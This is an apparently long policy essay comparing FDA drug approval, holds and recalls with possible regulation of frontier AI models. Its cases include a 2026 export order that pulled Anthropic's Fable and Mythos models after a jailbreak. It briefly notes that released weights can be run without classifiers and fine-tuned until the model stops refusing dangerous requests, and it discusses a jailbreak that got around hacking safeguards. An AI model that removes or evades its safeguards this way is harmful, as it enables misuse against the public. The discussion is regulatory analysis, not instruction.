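If R-9's developer publishes the weights, nobody can do these things reliably. A model's parameters are the numbers set during training, and a trillion of them might take up about a terabyte. Someone with a fast home connection could download the model in a little over two hours and pass it on at almost no cost. Users can run the weights without the company's classifiers, which are separate systems, and can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer has no logs of what they do, so it cannot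 report harm to a regulator as a drug company reports deaths. An order to withdraw R-9 would stop the official downloads, but existing copies would keep working.

Drug recalls are imperfect too, but patients use up their pills or the pills expire, and making more takes a factory that officials can inspect. Model weights don't wear out. California's SB 1047, the safety bill the governor vetoed in 2024, reflected this limit. Its shutdown duty applied only to models the developer still controlled, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

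A regulator would also have to weigh the benefits of publication. Hugging Face's staff, for example, used open-source models to reconstruct the attack on their systems. If a model as dangerous as R-9 were already public, blocking R-9's publication would achieve little.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so a regulator could require separate approval for it and ask for months of experience with the hosted version first. It could also require stronger evidence, including tests of what R-9 can do with its safeguards removed. But anyone who stole the weights would bypass every approval, so a regulator would have to check the developer's security before training produced a model worth stealing.

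## Do regulators decide better than developers?

Anyone who decides whether a product goes ahead can make two kinds of mistake. They can approve a product that harms people or does not work, or they can refuse or delay one that would have helped. If an agency raises its standard without getting better evidence, it will make fewer wrong approvals and more wrong refusals.

An agency with a veto rules only on products that a company already wants to sell. When the FDA wrongly approves a drug, the company has already made the same mistake and would have sold the drug without the FDA. A veto can therefore stop bad drugs but hardly ever adds any, though doctors may trust a bad drug more once the FDA has approved it. The drawbacks of the veto are the time and money spent on evidence and the good drugs wrongly refused. So the FDA does better than the companies would alone if the harm it prevents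 outweighs the good it delays or prevents.

### Promising products that failed

The FDA's *22 Case Studies*, published in January 2017, gives the agency's own evidence for delaying approval until larger trials are done. It describes drugs, vaccines and medical devices that had done well in phase 2 and then disappointed in phase 3. The larger trials failed to confirm that the product worked in 14 cases and that it was safe in one. In the other seven, they confirmed neither.

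One of the drugs was iniparib, for an aggressive form of breast cancer. In a phase 2 trial of 123 women, those who took it with chemotherapy typically lived 12.3 months, compared with 7.7 months on chemotherapy alone. In a phase 3 trial of 519 women, it did not significantly lengthen life. Another was Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's drug semagacestat, which in early trials lowered the level of a protein suspected of contributing to the disease. In phase 3, patients on the drug got worse faster than those on the placebo, and more of them developed skin cancer.

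Such reversals are common because phase 2 trials are small and researchers accept weaker evidence in them. Suppose 20 of 100 drugs work, and a phase 2 trial gives a good result for 80 percent of the drugs that work and 10 percent of those that don't. Then 24 drugs would look promising, but 8 of them wouldn't work. A company allowed to sell drugs after phase 2 would not know which 8 those were.

The FDA chose the 22 cases to make a point, so they do not show how often phase 2 results mislead. It also had critics to answer, and BioPharma Dive noted that people who thought the agency too slow were then rumored candidates to lead it. The FDA did not have to refuse most of these products, because the companies gave up on them after seeing the phase 3 results. The benefit came from the rule that a good phase 2 result is not usually enough for approval, which gave the companies a reason to run the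 larger trials.

### What the 1962 law cost

The best-known attempt to measure wrong refusals is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who tried to estimate how many new drugs Americans had lost because the 1962 law made companies prove that their drugs worked.

Peltzman built a statistical model of how many new drugs companies had introduced each year before the law, based mainly on the size of the prescription market two years earlier. The model predicted that without the law there would have been about 41 new drugs a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the agency. Companies introduced about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, and Peltzman blamed the law for the difference.

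He also had to work out whether the lost drugs had been worth having. If companies had been selling useless drugs through exaggerated claims, he reasoned, sales would have fallen as doctors found out. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that doctors had wasted little money before 1962. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay, sets out the resulting estimates:

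| Effect of the 1962 law on consumers | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | Gain of about $100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | Loss of $300 million to $400 million |
| Weaker competition, so higher prices | Loss of about $50 million |
| Net effect | Loss of about $250 million to $350 million |

Peltzman's estimate of the gain from the 1962 law depends on doctors finding out which drugs don't work. Seidman pointed out that a doctor seldom learns much from his own patients without a large controlled experiment, and typically relies on what the manufacturer tells him. A useless pill for an illness that clears up by itself could sell well for decades. In its review after the law passed, the FDA found about 30 percent of older products ineffective for their claimed uses, so Peltzman's estimate is probably too low.

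Critics also doubted that the law had caused the whole decline. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before Congress acted, and thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady.

Britain had no law like the American one in the 1960s, so it offers a comparison. From 1964 British companies submitted new drugs to a safety committee and promised to follow its advice, though it had no legal power to refuse them. Over the decade, new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. If American research would otherwise have followed the British pattern, the law cut its output by about half. William Wardell, a pharmacologist whose work Seidman describes, found that in the decade to 1971 the United States lagged considerably behind Britain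 in the number of drugs available. The law therefore did substantial harm, even if Peltzman overestimated it.

That lag has since disappeared. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 that the FDA took a median of 322 days to review new drugs between 2001 and 2010, compared with 366 days in Europe and 393 in Canada. The agency has also shown that it can hurry without dropping its main requirement. It authorized Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, three weeks after the company applied, based on a trial with more than 40,000 participants. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan calculates that accelerating the vaccines brought unprecedented net benefits, and treats the gain as a measure of the benefits lost to ordinary delay.

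Peltzman also tried to account for safety by comparing the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. Seidman called this part highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters or advances to expect. Anyone who tries the same calculation for frontier AI has even less evidence.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Since 1992 the FDA has reviewed drugs against target dates in return for fees from the industry. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest. For example, if companies withdrew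 2 percent of other drugs, they would withdraw about 10 percent of those approved just before a deadline.

Withdrawals are rare, so the true ratio for them could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28. FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that their own figures showed no significant link. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data and said the pattern remained. In 2017 Downing and colleagues studied a different set of drugs and found that those approved close to a deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety problems. Neither study was an experiment, and difficult applications may take longer to review, so the drugs approved near deadlines may have been riskier to begin with.

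FDA deadlines are only targets, and reviewers who need more time can miss them. Under Senator Warner's AI bills, the government's time to examine a model would end whether or not the testers had finished.

### Aducanumab: advisers overruled

Aducanumab, made by Biogen, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical phase 3 trials, each with more than 1,600 patients, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. That October it announced that later data had changed the results. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent less than those on placebo. In the other, the high dose had not helped.

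The FDA took the question to its advisory committee in November 2020. Ten of the 11 advisers voted that it was not reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. An FDA statistician also opposed approval.

The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021, on a different basis, called accelerated approval. This procedure lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease because it changes a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit. The FDA chose amyloid as the measurement, although its staff had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid that way. Three of the advisers resigned.

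Biogen first priced the drug at $56,000 a year. About 40 percent of the patients who took the high dose in the trials developed swelling or small bleeds in the brain, often without symptoms. In April 2022 Medicare, the government's insurance program for older people, decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials, which left Biogen with almost no market for it. That December, a congressional investigation found that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities" and that the FDA and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in a year. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 without completing the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

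The FDA's bet on amyloid had some basis. Lecanemab, a similar drug, slowed patients' decline modestly in a large trial in 2022. But the FDA approved aducanumab before it had adequate evidence, and it was the second trial that gave reason to doubt the drug worked. Now that the FDA generally expects only one pivotal trial, a company in Biogen's position might run just one and happen to get the favorable result.

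### Elevidys: reviewers overruled

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them in early adulthood. One infusion costs $3.2 million. In 2023 the FDA's reviewers recommended rejecting it, though outside advisers had favored approval by eight votes to six. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled his reviewers and approved it that June for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk.

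A trial of 125 boys then missed its main goal because the treated boys' movement scores were not significantly better after a year. Marks considered other results encouraging, and in June 2024 he overruled his staff again and extended the approval to everyone aged four or over with the disease, including those who could no longer walk. His critics thought he had lowered the standard for approval. But while families waited for better evidence, their sons would lose abilities that no later drug would restore.

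In March 2025 the maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, announced that a teenage patient who could not walk had died of liver failure. By June a second such patient had died, and Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy for patients who could not walk. In July it emerged that a man had died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus to carry the gene.

On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused to stop them for boys who could still walk, saying it had seen no new safety problem in that group. The same day, the FDA put Sarepta's trials for a related disease on clinical hold, which the company could not refuse. Three days later Sarepta agreed to pause all shipments. On July 28 the FDA allowed it to resume them for boys who could walk. In November the agency removed patients who cannot walk from the approved use and added a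 boxed warning about liver failure.

The FDA can suspend the license of a product that endangers health, but in July it began with a request. The company refused at first, which shows that a request may not be enough when the two sides read the evidence differently. The company's quick reversal suggests that the FDA's power to suspend the license mattered, although investors, doctors and hospitals were also alarmed.

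With both drugs, a senior FDA official gave the company the approval it wanted, against the advice of scientists who had examined the evidence. Biogen and Sarepta would hardly have been stricter if they had decided alone. The cases reflect badly on the judgment of the FDA's leaders, but they do not support leaving the decision to developers.

### Changes at the top of the FDA

Officials can also push the FDA toward refusing a product. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. forced Marks out in March 2025. A few days later the FDA missed its target date for fully approving Novavax's Covid-19 vaccine, and journalists reported that a senior political appointee had intervened to pause the approval. The agency approved the vaccine in May, but only for people aged 65 or over and for younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk.

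Vinay Prasad, an academic who had often criticized the FDA for approving drugs on weak evidence, took over Marks's center that month. He left at the end of July, soon after the dispute with Sarepta and while conservative activists were attacking him, but returned less than two weeks later. The center that reviews most ordinary drugs had at least five heads in 2025, including acting ones.

In September 2025 the FDA loosened its requirements for a drug the White House favored. At an event on autism with President Trump, officials said they would approve leucovorin, an old drug, for a rare folate deficiency in the brain that can cause autistic symptoms. They relied on published reports of patients, and the agency itself had asked the original manufacturer to apply. Price policy has also influenced how fast the FDA reviews drugs. Companies can qualify for its fast-review vouchers by lowering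 a drug's price. In November 2025 Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk got vouchers for obesity drugs on the same day they announced price agreements with Trump.

In February 2026 Prasad signed a letter refusing to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, reportedly against his staff's advice. He objected that the trial had compared it with a standard flu shot instead of the stronger one recommended for older people. Moderna published the letter and requested a meeting. Fifteen days after the letter was dated, the company announced that the FDA would review the vaccine after all, under a revised plan that treated people over 65 separately.

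Courts occasionally correct such decisions, though slowly. In 2011 the health secretary overruled the FDA's plan to let girls of any age buy the Plan B morning-after pill without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge called her decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the agency to lift the restriction. He could do so because the FDA had rules and past decisions to compare hers with.

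Political pressure produced, or at least risked, both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. A statute did not keep politics out, but it made the interference easier to see and sometimes easier to reverse.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 American officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, although they had no statute for approving such models. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, and both use the same underlying model. It sold Fable to the public with classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

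Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

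Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license for a particular export when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will get it. Just Security notes that the department regularly sends companies private notices of this kind about computer chips bound for China.

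It had never applied one to an AI model. The department had told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export, because the user never receives the software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence is aimed at certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal backing at least plausible on its face but thinks the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards were inadequate to justify such a broad ban.

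The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had declined. Sacks said the jailbreak opened up the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP, citing Politico, quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

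A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), which also includes the officials' account). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

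Officials also gave different accounts of what would end the ban. One told Axios on the first day that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Sacks said the next day that the administration would lift the ban once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised government testers earlier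 access to new models.

Whether the order was a wrong refusal depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same software flaws, and that all eight models the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one working attack that Amazon had obtained. If so, the government took a tool from hundreds of millions of people and gained very little. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testers, thought both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

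The government has not published an analysis that would support or rebut these results. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, was asked about the reports of Jassy's call. He said, "It wasn't based on a phone call", and added that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models (S&P Global (2026)). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary license applications, but the rules do not require them to review these letters.

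### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. On June 26, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had raised concerns, and officials were to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use the models to find weaknesses in software, DW reported.

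Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its delay as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. Government testers examined the models further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

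A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), July 8). The official pointed out that the June executive order rules out mandatory clearance. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. At the July hearing, S&P Global reported, Kessler said companies had learned that his bureau can restrict their models if they stay out of the voluntary process. A company can legally refuse a government request, but it cannot know how the government will respond.

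### A clinical hold and an export letter

| | Clinical hold | Order against Fable and Mythos | Request about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A published list of risks and defects in the trial | National security provisions that set no standard for a model's safety | Concerns about hacking; no published standard |
| Written explanation | Within 30 days | A letter with no specifics, according to Anthropic | None published |
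| What ends it | The sponsor answers every point, and the FDA agrees | Officials gave differing accounts; in practice, negotiation and a new classifier | Further testing and meetings |
| Deadline for an answer | 30 days after a complete response | None published | None published |
| Review | Reconsideration, an ombudsman and meetings with senior FDA officials | No announced procedure; a customer sued | No formal order to appeal |

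The FDA's procedure is less generous to developers than it may look. If the agency had put Fable on hold on June 12, it would not have owed Anthropic a written explanation until July 12, when the model was already back. In a real emergency, officials need to act before they have finished writing their explanation.

A clinical hold is also an imperfect comparison because Fable was already on sale, so Elevidys is a closer one. The FDA first asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys, the company refused, and patients who could walk went without the therapy for about a week. The FDA could act more selectively than Lutnick could, because it could put the trials on hold without restricting Elevidys and later let some patients back while excluding others. An export license restricts access by foreigners rather than dangerous uses. To comply with an order about jailbreaks, Anthropic had to cut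 off Americans too, including those using Fable for harmless tasks such as writing letters.

### What a statute would change

Some of what happened in June would probably happen under any outside body with the power to block a model. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and a company with its own interests then found a gap they had missed. An AI regulator would also depend on evidence from developers, customers and competitors, and would have to judge whether a competitor was exaggerating. Developers would make claims that the regulator could not quickly check. The threat of refusal would change what developers do, as it did when Anthropic built a new classifier in under three weeks. Officials would answer to politicians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly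 celebrated the order, but the FDA's record shows that a detailed law would not have kept political motives out.

Other features came from the lack of a law written for the purpose. Officials had no definition of an unacceptable jailbreak, so Anthropic could not have known before releasing Fable whether it would pass. They used a tool made for exports, which led to a worldwide shutdown. They gave one company an order but only made a request of another, and outsiders could not tell whether this was because the models differed or only because the companies' relationships with the government did. The word "approval" had no fixed meaning either. Anthropic thought it had the government's approval to release Fable, while the White House said of GPT-5.6 that no such approval exists. Under drug law, the FDA's approval is a formal decision that the agency can withdraw only by a set procedure.

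Getting a court to settle these questions is also hard. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. But the export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to argue that officials went outside the law altogether, not just that they judged the evidence badly.

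A proposal published in War on the Rocks deals with several of these faults. Congress would set up a body to evaluate models and, separately, give officials a narrow emergency power to act on its findings. Officials would have to give written reasons, keep the remedy in proportion to the danger and meet strict time limits, and a court could review their decision. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout. The FDA carries a similar burden when it stops a trial, since it must have one of the listed grounds, but the company carries it when it wants to sell a drug. The proposal would therefore help against a danger that someone has already found, but it would do little about a model like R-9 if no one had yet tested its skill with pathogens, because officials would have no evidence to act on.

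Moderna got the FDA to reverse its refusal in 15 days, about as fast as Anthropic got its models back. The FDA's letter to Moderna described the fault it found in the company's trial, and Moderna could publish the letter, answer the objection and let outside scientists judge whether it was sound. After Fable returned, outsiders could compare Anthropic's tests only with officials' statements to reporters.
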